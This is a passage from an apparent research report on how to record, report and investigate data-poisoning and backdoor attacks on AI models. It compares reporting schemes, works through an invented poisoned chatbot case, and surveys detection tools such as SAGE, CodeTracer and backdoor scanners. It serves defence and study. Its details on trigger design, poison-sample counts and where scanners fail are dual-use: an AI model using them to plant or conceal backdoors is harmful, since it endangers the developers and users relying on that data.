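The CVE Program has become more open to AI. Its board discussed poisoning in August 2023, and the minutes mention that numbering authorities might not realise they could already assign numbers to AI flaws (CVE Program, 2023). The programme had by then issued at least one such number, CVE-2019-20634, for a flaw related to copying a model. A workshop the following April found no reason to exclude flaws in large language models (CVE Program, 2024). Under the current rules, authorities may not decide whether to assign a number solely on the basis that a product uses AI.

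By October 2025 a working group had drafted a guide to when flaws in AI products should receive CVE numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) report the group's view that most problems arise in the applications around models rather than in the models. That is probably right for the minutes' examples, prompt injection and unsafe file loading, but it would not help someone report a poisoned dataset.

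More recently, Cybersecurity Dive reports, the programme gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign numbers to flaws that their models find in certain software. This does not create a new way to report poisoned models.

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a team of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. The agents judged about 2,000 of them (1.57%) relevant to AI. Roughly two thirds of these were ordinary flaws in the AI supply chain, and the rest, about 670, involved attacks on AI as such. Maugeri also found that some of NIST's attack categories were underrepresented, but we can't tell from the records whether such attacks are rare or go unreported because they don't fit CVE.

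*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest proposal, a single form that works with existing databases. The paper compares 12 reporting systems, which have from seven to 53 fields. Only three accept anonymous reports. The proposed form builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper on reports from outside researchers, and covers any flaw, hazard, vulnerability or incident, whether or not anyone has been harmed. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required. Reporters first indicate whether harm has occurred and whether someone could exploit the flaw on purpose, then see only the relevant questions. They can send the completed report to several developers, security agencies and databases at once.

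This removes the harm threshold and much of the duplicated paperwork, which weakens the claim that adapting existing reports will fail. Bieringer and colleagues' own proposals also reuse existing documents, such as model cards, which describe a model's training and intended use. But Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data to future work. Their system chooses who receives a report partly based on the model the reporter names. Someone who finds a poisoned dataset may not know which models developers have trained on it, and some of those developers may have no channel for receiving reports. Of the 264 AI vendors examined in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, 36% had no disclosure channel.

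## What should a report of such an attack record?

A company that finds a poisoned dataset often can't contact everyone who trained on it, so its report needs enough detail for those developers to recognise the data in their own storage. The scheme that Bieringer and colleagues propose in the current version of *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* comes closest to this.

### One record for the weakness and one for the event

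The vulnerability record has 17 fields, with codes starting with V, and the incident record has 18, with codes starting with I. Both begin with an identifier, the reporter's name and organisation, and a date, which can be an interval or an estimate. Other people can use the identifier to refer to the case, contact the reporter with questions, and use the date to help decide which of their own downloads to check.

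Field V1.5 lists the incidents that a vulnerability has caused, and I1.5 lists the vulnerabilities behind an incident. A curator who fixes a vulnerability in a dataset can follow these links to find victims who still have to retrain their models. Both records end with space for comments. In the sample comment, an attack works on one version of a model and fails on two others, so users of the unaffected versions can keep running them. The incident record also links to similar cases in other databases (I4.1), so statisticians can avoid counting one event twice.

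The rest of the vulnerability record describes the system and the attack. The decisions in the last column are examples.

| Field | Content | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| V2.1 Model type | For example, a transformer or a support vector machine | Whether to test similar models |
| V2.2 Model version | The exact name and size | Whether to withdraw this version |
| V2.3 Model specification | A model card, the weights or a link to them | Whether an outsider can try to reproduce the attack |
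| V2.4 Intended use | The purpose that the provider states | How urgently to act |
| V2.5 Data | Public datasets and any changes to them | Whether to warn others who used the same dataset |
| V2.6 Model weights | The parent model and how the team adapted it | Whether to test the parent and its other descendants |
| V2.7 Code | Public libraries and repositories | Which packages to replace |
| V2.8 Hardware | The machine, and whether it could have contributed | Whether to examine the machine as well as the files |
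| V2.9 System prompt | The standing instructions of a generative model | Whether to change those instructions |
| V2.10 Attack | The method, technique or tool | Which defences and tests to use |
| V2.11 Model-exclusive vulnerability | Whether the attacker targeted the model alone | Which team should lead the investigation |

(The scheme's own table prints the hardware code as V3.8, although it stands between V2.7 and V2.9.)

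V2.5 is the most useful field for a poisoned dataset, since other users can search for the dataset's name. But the instructions for V2.5 cover only the name, the web address and any changes the team made. The sample entry for code is more precise and gives a library's version number and the date the team copied a repository. Entries for data should be just as precise, since the files at a web address can change.

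Reporters can use any framework for V2.10, so the ATLAS and NIST identifiers fit there. V2.11 is awkward for poisoning because the attacker changes the data to change the model. A reporter could reasonably answer yes or no and should explain the choice.

### What happened, and what followed

The incident record covers the circumstances (I2) and the implications (I3).

| Field | Content | Decision it supports |
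|---|---|---|
| I2.1 Physical domain | Whether the AI interacts physically with people or objects | Whether to stop a machine before investigating |
| I2.2 Lifecycle stage | The model's stage, from inception to retirement | Which files and staff to start with |
| I2.3 Actual use | The use at the time, if it differed from the intended one | Whether to restrict the use or repair the model |
| I2.4 Access | Who could reach the model, its inputs and its data | Whose access to examine or remove |
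| I2.5 Security measures | The defences, their settings and how the attacker got past them | Whether others should still rely on these defences |
| I2.6 Fail-safe measures | For example, handing over to a person | Whether the service can continue during repairs |
| I2.7 Attacker's intent | Evidence that someone acted on purpose | Whether to treat the event as an attack or an accident |
| I3.1 Regulatory violation | Any law, standard or policy that the incident breached | Which authority to contact |
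| I3.2 Resulting harm | The kind of harm and who suffered it | Who needs help |
| I3.3 Security impact | The effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability | Whether to replace keys, retrain or restore the service |
| I3.4 Generalisation | Whether other AI systems could be affected | Whether to issue a wider warning |

A report of a poisoning attack should give two lifecycle stages (I2.2), one for the attack and one for the harm, because the attacker may act during development, months before the model harms anyone. An investigator who reads only "operation" would start with the logs of the live service and could overlook the training data.

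The sample entry for security measures shows how detail can help. A team had trained its model to resist distorted inputs, using three strengths of distortion on 10% of the dataset. The training distortions limited how much any single value could change, but the attacker limited the overall size of the change, so the training did not protect against the attack. Other teams can see from this entry that the defence has a specific gap, so they need not abandon it.

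A warning about shared data fits naturally in I3.4, where the sample entry is that other AI systems might be affected if they rely on the same dataset. The person filing the report may struggle to assess this and the other implications, especially if they are an engineer who does not deal with customers or lawyers. Bieringer and colleagues suggest giving this part to a committee or to the company's risk managers.

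### Do different people give the same answers?

Bieringer and colleagues built the scheme from suggestions by twelve experts and from published research. Six of the experts suggested recording the attacker's intent, three suggested the defences already in place, two suggested the supply chain, and one suggested hardware.

After four of the researchers had removed duplicate questions, two of them used the scheme to describe 16 incidents and then reworded or rearranged much of it. Three researchers tested the new version on five incidents from existing databases. Because the answers are open-ended, the team measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the overlap between two sets of labels:

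J = labels that both people used / labels that at least one of them used

Suppose one person labels an incident "public dataset", "backdoor", "integrity" and "financial loss". Another person chooses the same labels except for "reputational damage" in place of "financial loss". They share three labels and use five between them, so

J = 3 / 5 = 0.6

In the test, the index ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 per incident, with a mean of 0.71. If two people each use ten labels and share eight, the index is 8 / 12, or 0.67. If they share nine, it is 9 / 11, or 0.82. The mean is therefore equivalent to sharing slightly more than eight labels in ten.

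The researchers also had ChatGPT fill in the scheme for cases from the AI Incident Database. Its agreement with the human coders was about 0.55, roughly what two people would get if they agreed on seven labels in ten. The researchers concluded that language models should only support human coders, and they prefer to fill in fields automatically from model cards. Model cards can supply much of the V2 section, but developers write them before an attack, so they don't describe what the attacker did.

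The test covered only five incidents. The three coders had also helped write the scheme, so coders who had not would probably agree less. The Jaccard index, unlike Cohen's kappa, does not correct for chance agreement. Agreement also does not show that the answers are right, because people who read the same incomplete account can make the same mistake.

The coders' disagreements matter more for pipeline attacks than the average does. The largest were about harm, a subject in which two of the coders had much less background than the third. The coders also disagreed about whether an incident could affect other systems, and Bieringer and colleagues know of no standard way to assess this. The field that should prompt a warning to others is therefore one of the less reliable ones. A reporter can make it more reliable by supplementing an opinion about the risk with facts that readers can check against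 their own records, such as the dataset version.

In early 2025 the researchers sent the scheme to the original experts and some new ones. This round led to no significant changes, but several experts promised to try the scheme on incidents inside their own companies. Such trials would be a better test than coding database entries, because the victim has the logs and the data but also has reasons to leave things out.

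### Facts that reporters don't know or won't share

Early feedback included complaints that the scheme was bureaucratic and called for information that the reporter might not know or that a company would not want to share. Bieringer and colleagues reply that a subset of the fields may be better in some cases, but they leave open which fields should be compulsory. This weakens their reply, because if one company leaves out the dataset and another leaves out the date, nobody can tell whether the two incidents have the same source.

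In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) allow for missing facts with a template that has initial, follow-up and final reports, which the receiving body links with one identifier. The initial report contains what the reporter can reasonably provide at that point, such as the system, how people were using it, the main harms and the suspected causes. For dates, numbers of people and economic damage, the reporter also marks whether the answer is known, estimated or unknown.

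This would suit poisoning well, since a company may notice a model's odd behaviour weeks before it finds the altered data. Writing "unknown" is also better than leaving a blank, which could mean that nobody looked, the question did not apply or the company refused to answer. A "withheld" option would let companies keep a fact secret without making it look like a gap in the investigation.

### How other lists compare

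*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) lists 15 elements for a proposed database of AI vulnerabilities. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes nine components for mandatory AI incident reports. It draws on 12 AI databases and documents and on seven reporting systems from transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. The table compares both with Bieringer and colleagues' scheme and with Sidhu and colleagues' template for initial and follow-up reports.

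| Subject | Bieringer and colleagues | Fazelnia and colleagues | Dixon and Frase | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Attacks on AI | AI vulnerabilities | Incidents and near misses from any cause | Incidents from any cause |
| Training data | Source and changes | Part of the model details in the sample entry | Datasheet | "Data issue" tick-box, free text |
| Attack | Method, access and intent | Weakness type, exploitability | Data poisoning as one technical factor | Free text on suspected causes |
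| Existing defences | Security and fail-safe measures | No separate element | Safeguards and policies | Known limitations or safety measures |
| Dates | One date or interval | Date someone first identified or reported it | First and last known incidents | Start, detection and end |
| Damage | Harm, security impact, regulatory violation | Impact, severity score | Seven types of harm, seven severity factors | Harm types, people affected, economic damage |
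| Repair | No separate field | Mitigation, status | Incident response | Date of return to normal |

Repair is the clearest gap in Bieringer and colleagues' scheme. Their field for fail-safe measures covers what limited the damage at the time, but a developer fixing the same problem also wants to know whether retraining removed the backdoor. Fazelnia and colleagues include both the recommended repair and its current status. They also want each repair method listed with its limits. In their example, a filter for unusual training examples is fast on large datasets but does not work against label flipping, so a victim of label flipping would know to try another method.

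Their severity score is less convincing. The sample entry, for a membership inference attack, has a severity of 9.0 out of 10. But the paper calls for a new way to score AI vulnerabilities and leaves its design to future research, so other reporters could not reproduce the 9.0. The entry also has only one date, the report date of 25 March 2024, although researchers had published the attack in 2017. A reader who used that date to decide which systems to check would miss those from the previous seven years.

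Dixon and Frase propose the most useful reporting threshold for poisoning that defenders catch early. They include events in which someone intercepted the harm as near misses, so poisoned images that a company deletes before training could qualify. They would require reports of near misses, partly because such reports can reveal which conditions prevented the harm. CSET, the research centre that published their work, also recommends an independent agency to find out what reporters cannot discover at the time.

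They would also require a datasheet, a document that describes how people collected a dataset, what it contains and what it is for. This is more than most news-based databases record. But curators write a datasheet for the dataset they meant to publish, so it won't show whether an intruder later altered a few hundred records.

Reporters may also have trouble with Dixon and Frase's division of causes into technical factors and other factors, which should help separate accidents from deliberate harm. Dixon and Frase class data poisoning as a technical factor, and abuse by users and a lack of safeguards as other factors. Someone who poisons a model by sending it messages is both poisoning data and abusing the system as a user, so a reporter should fill in both parts.

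### An invented case

The following case is invented, including all names, dates and figures. HelpTalk is a public dataset of 400,000 customer questions with suitable answers. On 3 March 2026 an intruder logs in with a maintainer's password and replaces the file with one that contains 240 altered examples. In each, the question includes an unusual style of order code, and the answer sends the customer to a payment page that the intruder controls. A routine update overwrites the altered file on 31 March, and nobody notices that it was there.

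Larkfield, a company that runs chatbots for online shops, downloads HelpTalk on 9 March and fine-tunes three models on it. Two never leave testing. The third answers customers from 2 April to 21 April, when a complaint leads staff to the false payment page. By then 31 customers have received the link, and four have paid a total of $620.

Larkfield could complete Bieringer and colleagues' two records as follows. The last column adapts Sidhu and colleagues' labels for uncertainty.

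| Field | Larkfield's entry | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| V1.1–V1.3 Identifier and reporter | V-01; security lead, Larkfield | Known |
| V1.4 Date | 9 March to 21 April 2026 | Known |
| V1.5 Caused incidents | I-01 | Known |
| V2.1–V2.3 Model | Language model, Larkfield Support 2; model card attached, weights not public | Known |
| V2.4 Intended use | Answering customers' questions about orders | Known |
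| V2.5 Data | HelpTalk, with a link; no changes by Larkfield | Known |
| V2.6 Model weights | Fine-tuned from a public model | Known |
| V2.7 Code | List of libraries and versions attached | Known |
| V2.8 Hardware | Rented processors; probably played no part | Estimated |
| V2.9 System prompt | Attached; includes the address of the real payment page | Known |
| V2.10 Attack | NISTAML.023, Backdoor Poisoning; MITRE ATLAS data version 2026.07, AML.T0020, Poison Training Data | Known |
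| V2.11 Model-exclusive vulnerability | No; the intruder altered the dataset to reach customers through the model | Estimated |
| I1.1–I1.3 Identifier and reporter | I-01; security lead, Larkfield | Known |
| I1.4 Date | 2 to 21 April 2026 | Known |
| I1.5 Associated vulnerabilities | V-01 | Known |
| I2.1 Physical domain | No | Known |
| I2.2 Lifecycle stage | Poison entered during development; harm occurred in operation | Known |
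| I2.3 Actual use | Same as intended | Known |
| I2.4 Access | Anyone could download HelpTalk, and its maintainers could change it; customers could only query the model | Known |
| I2.5 Security measures | Filters for spam and offensive text, which the altered examples passed; no check of the file's hash | Known |
| I2.6 Fail-safe measures | Staff switched off the chatbot and answered by hand | Known |
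| I2.7 Attacker's intent | Yes; all 240 answers lead to the same false page | Known |
| I3.1 Regulatory violation | Lawyers still assessing | Unknown |
| I3.2 Resulting harm | Four customers lost $620 in total | Estimated, as others may not have complained |
| I3.3 Security impact | Integrity: the model gave false payment details | Known |
| I3.4 Generalisation | Yes, for models trained on the same copy of HelpTalk | Estimated |
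| I4.1 Links to other incidents | None found | Unknown |

The comments fields (V3.1 and I4.2) are still empty. Larkfield will need them to identify the bad version of the dataset, because another HelpTalk user can learn from the completed entries only that some version was bad. Sidhu and colleagues also list as an open question whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many. Here, a single record that includes the number 31 would make the common cause clearer, because 31 separate records would make one attack look like many.

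### Pipeline facts without a field

Five facts that other developers need have no field of their own in Bieringer and colleagues' scheme.

| Fact | Value in the invented case | Nearest field |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot hash | The hash of the file that Larkfield downloaded on 9 March | V2.5 Data |
| Count and share of altered records | 240 of 400,000, or 0.06% | V2.5 Data |
| Exposure window | Altered file online from 3 to 31 March; model in use from 2 to 21 April | V1.4 and I1.4 Date |
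| Trigger | The unusual style of order code | V2.10 Attack |
| Models trained since | Three, of which two stayed in testing | V1.5 Caused incidents |

Another team can use the hash to check in seconds whether it has the same file. Dates alone are less reliable, because a team that used a mirror site in April might have received the March version, while one that downloaded from the original site on 1 April would not. But the hash of a whole file no longer matches once someone shuffles the data, changes its format or keeps only part of it, so Larkfield should also provide a hash or an identifier for each altered record.

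The count and the share serve different purposes. For a backdoor, the count seems to matter more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that 50 to 90 examples were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Larkfield's 240 could easily be enough too, even though a share of 0.06% sounds harmless. A team that had trained on a random tenth of HelpTalk would have received about 24 of them and might have avoided the backdoor, but it would still need to test its model.

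The share is useful for planning a manual inspection. If someone reads n randomly chosen examples, the chance of finding at least one altered record is about

1 − (1 − 0.0006)ⁿ

A sample of 100 examples has only a 5.8% chance of including an altered record. A reader would need about 5,000 examples for a 95% chance, and would also have to recognise the altered record on sight. A team that had checked 100 examples and found nothing wrong could see from the report that its inspection was nearly worthless.

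The exposure window includes two periods. Other developers need to know when the altered file was available, and Larkfield's customers need to know when the model was in use. A single date field per record will capture both only if the reporter thinks to include them. In the table above, V1.4 covers the time from Larkfield's download to the model's withdrawal. This is useful inside the company but leaves out the first six days on which other people could have downloaded the file.

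Another team can use the trigger to test its own model by sending questions with and without the order code and comparing the answers. If the report omits the trigger, the team may find nothing. But publishing it also helps anyone who wants to exploit an unrepaired model, so Larkfield might first share it only with HelpTalk's maintainers and known users.

The two models in testing are the easiest details to leave out of the report. They harmed nobody, so they do not count as incidents under the current definition, and V1.5 has no place for them. The model fields describe one model at a time, so Larkfield must either file three vulnerability records or fit three models into one. V2.6 links a model only to its parent. If Larkfield had shared one of the test models with a partner, who then fine-tuned it, the record would not lead anyone to the partner's version.

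The other lists fill some of these gaps. Fazelnia and colleagues include an element for affected products, which could hold all three models. Sidhu and colleagues let reporters repeat the system fields for each model that may have contributed to an incident, but the two test models did not contribute to this one. Fazelnia and colleagues also propose an AI bill of materials with fields for a dataset's source, size, collection, processing and labelling. The bill has no field for a hash, so two teams with different copies of HelpTalk could have identical entries.

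### Essential and desirable items

No published scheme contains the list below. It is inferred from the comparison and the invented case, and nobody has tested it on real reports. It is meant for attacks on data and models. A report on a compromised library would need to give the package name and malicious versions instead of the altered records.

These items are essential, even if some of the first answers are "unknown":

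- the dataset or model, with its source, version, download date and hash
- how many records the attacker altered, out of how many, and how to recognise them
- when the altered version was available, and when any affected model was in use
- what the model does wrong and, for a backdoor, what triggers it
- every model trained on the altered data or derived from such a model, and whether it is still in use
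- how the attacker got access, and any evidence that they acted on purpose
- what repair the reporter has tried, and whether the model passed a test afterwards
- a contact, a report number, and a mark for each answer that is estimated, unknown or withheld

These are desirable:

- taxonomy labels, with their versions
- how someone noticed the attack, and which checks missed it
- the people harmed, the size of their losses and any laws broken
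- a harmless demonstration on a public model
- the system prompt and hardware, if they could have played a part

A report should include how someone noticed the attack, because automatic monitoring misses a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis by Yan and others in which people reported 38.3% of the production incidents in generative AI cloud services. Larkfield also learned of its backdoor from a customer. Harm is on the second list only because other developers can check their data without knowing about it. An authority deciding which of two incidents to investigate first would move harm to the first list.

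## What evidence must be kept for a report to be possible?

Larkfield, the invented company with the poisoned chatbot, could describe the attack only because people had kept records. To give the hash of the file it downloaded on 9 March, for example, it had to have saved either the hash or the file itself. Most of the essential facts in a report depend on records made before anyone suspects an attack.

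| Fact in the report | What must already exist |
|---|---|
| Which version of the dataset was bad | The file as downloaded, or its hash from that day |
| How many records the attacker altered | A trusted earlier copy, or a hash for each record |
| When the altered version was available | The curator's version history |
| What the model does wrong, and what triggers it | Logs of inputs and answers, and the faulty model itself |
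| Which models learned from the data | Training logs that name the exact files used |
| How the attacker got in | Logs of who read or changed the data |
| Whether the repair worked | A saved test that the faulty model fails |

### What a hash can and cannot prove

With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. In practice, nobody can find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so comparing hashes shows whether two files are identical. The comparison doesn't show how they differ or whether either is safe.

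Suppose the HelpTalk records include these hashes, which are invented and shortened:

| Copy of HelpTalk | Hash |
|---|---|
| Maintainers' file, 2 March | 7c1e |
| Larkfield's download, 9 March | b04f |
| Larkfield's stored file, 21 April | b04f |

The last two hashes match, so nobody changed the file while Larkfield had it. The first two differ, so the file changed between 2 and 9 March, though a routine update would also have changed the hash. If a dishonest contributor had instead added the 240 bad examples when the maintainers first compiled HelpTalk, all three hashes would have matched and Larkfield would still have trained a poisoned model.

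A hash for the whole file also can't show which records changed. For that, the maintainers need a hash for each record. At 32 bytes each, hashes for HelpTalk's 400,000 records take up only 12.8 megabytes.

The May 2025 guidance from the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their partners adds two steps to the hash checks that Carlini and colleagues proposed. Curators should regularly re-download the listed items to check for changes, and users should sign the dataset when they ingest it. Raw web crawls have no original version to hash, so the agencies suggest relying on consensus, for example by trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. That would stop someone who controls a single domain, but not a propaganda campaign that posts the same message across many sites.

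### Signatures, versions and bills of materials

An attacker who can replace a file can often replace the hash published beside it. A digital signature prevents this if the signer keeps the private key somewhere else, because anyone can check the signature but only the holder of the key can make one. The agencies want curators to sign the original data, and everyone who later revises it to sign their changes.

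In the HelpTalk case, the intruder had a maintainer's password. If the maintainer kept the signing key on a separate device, the altered file would have had no valid signature, and Larkfield could have rejected it. If the same password gave access to the key, the signature would have been valid and would have pointed to an innocent maintainer. Similarly, a valid signature on a model file shows that the weights are the ones the publisher released, but a dishonest publisher can sign a backdoored model.

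Dataset versioning keeps earlier versions available so that investigators can compare them. The signed database that the agencies recommend does this, and they want each new entry to note what changed. A failed certificate check should stop the training run and lead to a full audit. The agencies also advise against storing suspicious data, but a company that followed this advice literally would destroy evidence. It's safer to move such data to a separate store that no training job can read.

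An AI bill of materials helps trace a bad component to the systems that contain it. Two common formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP. Both can list datasets and models as well as software, with a hash for each. If Larkfield gave its customers such a list, they could search it for the bad version of HelpTalk. Bieringer and colleagues recommend these lists for tracing a weakness through the supply chain. They add that ordinary users may also report problems, so they too need to be able to find the exact version number. The list can include only what its author knows, so the entry for a downloaded model may have no information about its training data.

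A datasheet helps investigators know what normal data should look like. If HelpTalk's datasheet recorded that all the questions came from one shop with one style of order code, the attacker's unusual codes would stand out. The agencies warn that data is hard to interpret without metadata and that attackers can alter metadata too, so curators should sign the datasheet along with the data.

Training logs link a model to the data it was trained on. A useful log contains the hashes of the data files, the code version, the settings, the random seed and the order in which the examples were fed to the model. The order could reveal an attack like the one by Shumailov and colleagues, which reorders the examples without changing any stored file. This works only if a program other than the compromised data loader writes the log.

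Companies should also keep these records for at least as long as any model trained on the data is in use, because a backdoor can stay hidden for that whole time. If a company has to delete the data earlier, it can keep the hashes and compare them with somebody else's copy.

### Searching the training data

Without a trusted earlier copy of the data, investigators have to look for the poison itself. Outlier tests look for examples that don't fit in with the rest, but what counts as unusual depends on the attack. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) studied an attack that lowers a classifier's accuracy by adding points near the middle of the wrong class. Many outlier tests look for points far from their neighbours, but these points were unusually close together, so the researchers flagged points whose average distance to their neighbours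 was very small. This found all the poison with no false alarms on two standard image sets. They designed the test after studying this attack, so the perfect score is little evidence of how it would do against an unfamiliar one.

Outlier tests on a model's internal activity have a similar weakness. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), two such tests detected a simple trigger well but did little better than guessing on one that depended on context. The paper's own method, which doesn't rely on patterns of internal activity, was nearly perfect on both.

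People are no more reliable. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisoned images that had correct labels. SAGE, their own method from October 2026, starts with a few examples that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. In the main test there were 22 of these: two clean images from each of ten classes, and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different image collection measures how similar every other image is to each of the 22. The image's score is

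score = Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ)

where sⱼ is the similarity to confirmed example j, and gⱼ is 1 if that example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. A larger τ gives more weight to the closest matches. Suppose τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to one poisoned example and 0.7 and 0.6 to two clean ones. Then

score = e⁹ / (e⁹ + e⁷ + e⁶) ≈ 0.84

SAGE removes every image that scores 0.5 or more. The table gives average results for attacks on a single target image.

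| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Poisoned images found | 480–500 of 500 | 126 of 250 |
| Images removed | 769–995 | 187 |
| Share of removed images that were clean | 35–51% | 33% |
| Attack success without SAGE | 15–100% | 30% |
| Attack success with SAGE | 0–5% | 10% |

SAGE was less effective against four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, reducing their success rates from at least 90% to between 13% and 46%. Training the network took about 30 minutes, and scanning 50,000 images took four minutes. Across the attacks on single targets, cleaning CIFAR-10 lowered the final model's accuracy by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

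Some rival methods discarded far more data than SAGE. Against gradient matching, EPIC removed about 20,000 of the 50,000 images but found only about 60 of the 500 poisoned ones. SAGE does worse when the confirmed clean images aren't spread evenly across the classes. In that case, it removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images instead of a few hundred.

These error rates affect what a company can report. In one test, SAGE removed 995 images, of which about 490 were poisoned. A company that reported all 995 as altered would roughly double the attack's reported size, so it should report the numbers of flagged and confirmed records separately.

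SAGE also needs those two confirmed poisons to start, and inspectors usually miss them. Old hashes can help identify images that changed after their domains were sold, which are good candidates for an expert to examine closely.

### Working back from the model's mistake

Influence methods estimate which training examples caused a given wrong answer. In the earlier example, the nearest-mean classifier assigned the test point at 6 to class A after an attacker added a point at 13. Removing the attacker's point and recalculating returns the test point to B, the correct class, while removing any one of the six original points instead leaves it in A.

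The direct way to measure a training example's effect on a model is to retrain the model without it, but nobody can retrain a large network once for every example. Influence methods instead estimate the effect from gradients, which developers rarely keep. One gradient for a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so storing one for each of 80,000 examples would take more than 1,100 terabytes.

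Some training systems can store a more manageable record. In federated learning, participants train on their own data and send a central server only their changes to the model. The method in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) identifies the participants who caused a mistake, but only if the server saved the model and each participant's changes at some points during training.

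*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool for investigating models that suggest code to programmers. It doesn't use gradients and needs only the fine-tuning data and a user's report containing the prompt and the bad suggestion. A language model summarises what makes the suggestion unsafe, a search finds the 500 most similar training files, and the language model then judges whether each contains the same unsafe logic.

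The researchers fine-tuned models on 80,000 clean files plus, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones. CodeTracer missed between 0% and 3% of the poisoned files across eight attacks and three kinds of unsafe code. An older method, Poison Forensics, missed between 17% and 89%. Each investigation cost about $0.33 and took at most 47 seconds. When the researchers removed the files CodeTracer identified, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time.

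As with membership inference, false alarms can outnumber correct results. In one test, CodeTracer flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, but there were only 20 poisoned files, so about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. Some of those clean files may have contained the same unsafe code because a programmer was careless. CodeTracer compares what code does, so it can't distinguish a careless mistake from a deliberate attack.

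Gao and colleagues also assume that users report honestly. Someone could falsely report a bad suggestion to make a company delete good data or suspect an innocent contributor. The researchers recommend that a person review each report, and the company can check it against its own logs of the model's answers.

### Scanning the model for a backdoor

A company that downloaded a finished model may have no training data to search. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes what a multi-year US intelligence research programme learned about scanning models for hidden behaviour. Weight analysis, which looks for unusual statistics in the weights, is fast and works best on small models when the investigator has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing but was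 arguably the more successful approach, especially as models grew.

Both can raise false alarms because clean models also learn bad shortcuts. If most photos of cows in a training set show grass, the model may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a scanner may report grass as a trigger. Attackers can exploit such a shortcut even though nobody planted it.

Weak backdoors can also make detectors unreliable. Four detectors that had perfect scores on language models with reliable backdoors gave very uneven results on models whose backdoors worked less often, and the worst results were about as good as random guessing. In an earlier test on question-answering models, though, most detectors lost little accuracy on weak backdoors.

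*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Microsoft scanner that exploits memorised training data. The scanner prompts the model with only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Poisoned models often respond by repeating their poisoned examples. The scanner picks out strings that recur in the outputs and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour in ways typical of a trigger, such as making its answers much less varied.

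*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. If backdoors are rare, most positive scans could be false alarms, so a company should run further tests before it names the publisher.

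The approach also works only if the model's outputs expose the poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 sampled outputs had anything to do with it. AI News reports that the Microsoft scanner focuses on fixed triggers and may struggle with ones that depend on context. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew what the backdoor did.

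Even a successful scan may not recover the attacker's exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often work too. In one small model, a single piece of a five-piece trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. A report should therefore say that a recovered trigger works but may be only part of the original, since another team may need to search its data for a longer phrase.

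### Retraining without the suspect data

The most direct way to test whether suspect examples caused a fault is to retrain the model without them. Investigators should also train comparison models without the same number of randomly chosen examples. If the fault disappears only when the suspect examples are removed, they probably helped cause it.

Results vary between training runs, so one run isn't enough. If the fault disappears in all three of three retrained models, the true rate at which retraining removes it could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. With ten out of ten, the lower limit rises to 74%. Larkfield could probably do ten runs, because it only fine-tuned an existing model.

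Repeating pretraining is much more expensive. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per weight per token. For the 13-billion-parameter model in the gibberish experiments, that gives

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² calculations

One run would take a modern AI processor about 14,000 hours at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Three test runs and three comparison runs would take about 85,000 processor-hours, or roughly $170,000 at $2 an hour. The same runs would cost far more for the largest commercial models.

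Saved checkpoints can provide a cheaper way to test whether suspect data introduced a fault. If the fault already appears in a copy of the model saved before the data arrived, the data didn't introduce it. A checkpoint of the 13-billion-parameter model takes up about 26 gigabytes, so a developer could keep 100 of them in 2.6 terabytes.

Retraining can also mislead investigators. Suppose an attacker plants 500 documents when 250 would be enough, and investigators find and remove 100. The backdoor survives because 400 remain, and the investigators may wrongly clear the 100 they found. Investigators could also blame the wrong supplier. In one of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned lists had no visible effect until the researchers added clean ones, so removing the clean lists would have made the fault disappear.

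### Why the cause may stay uncertain

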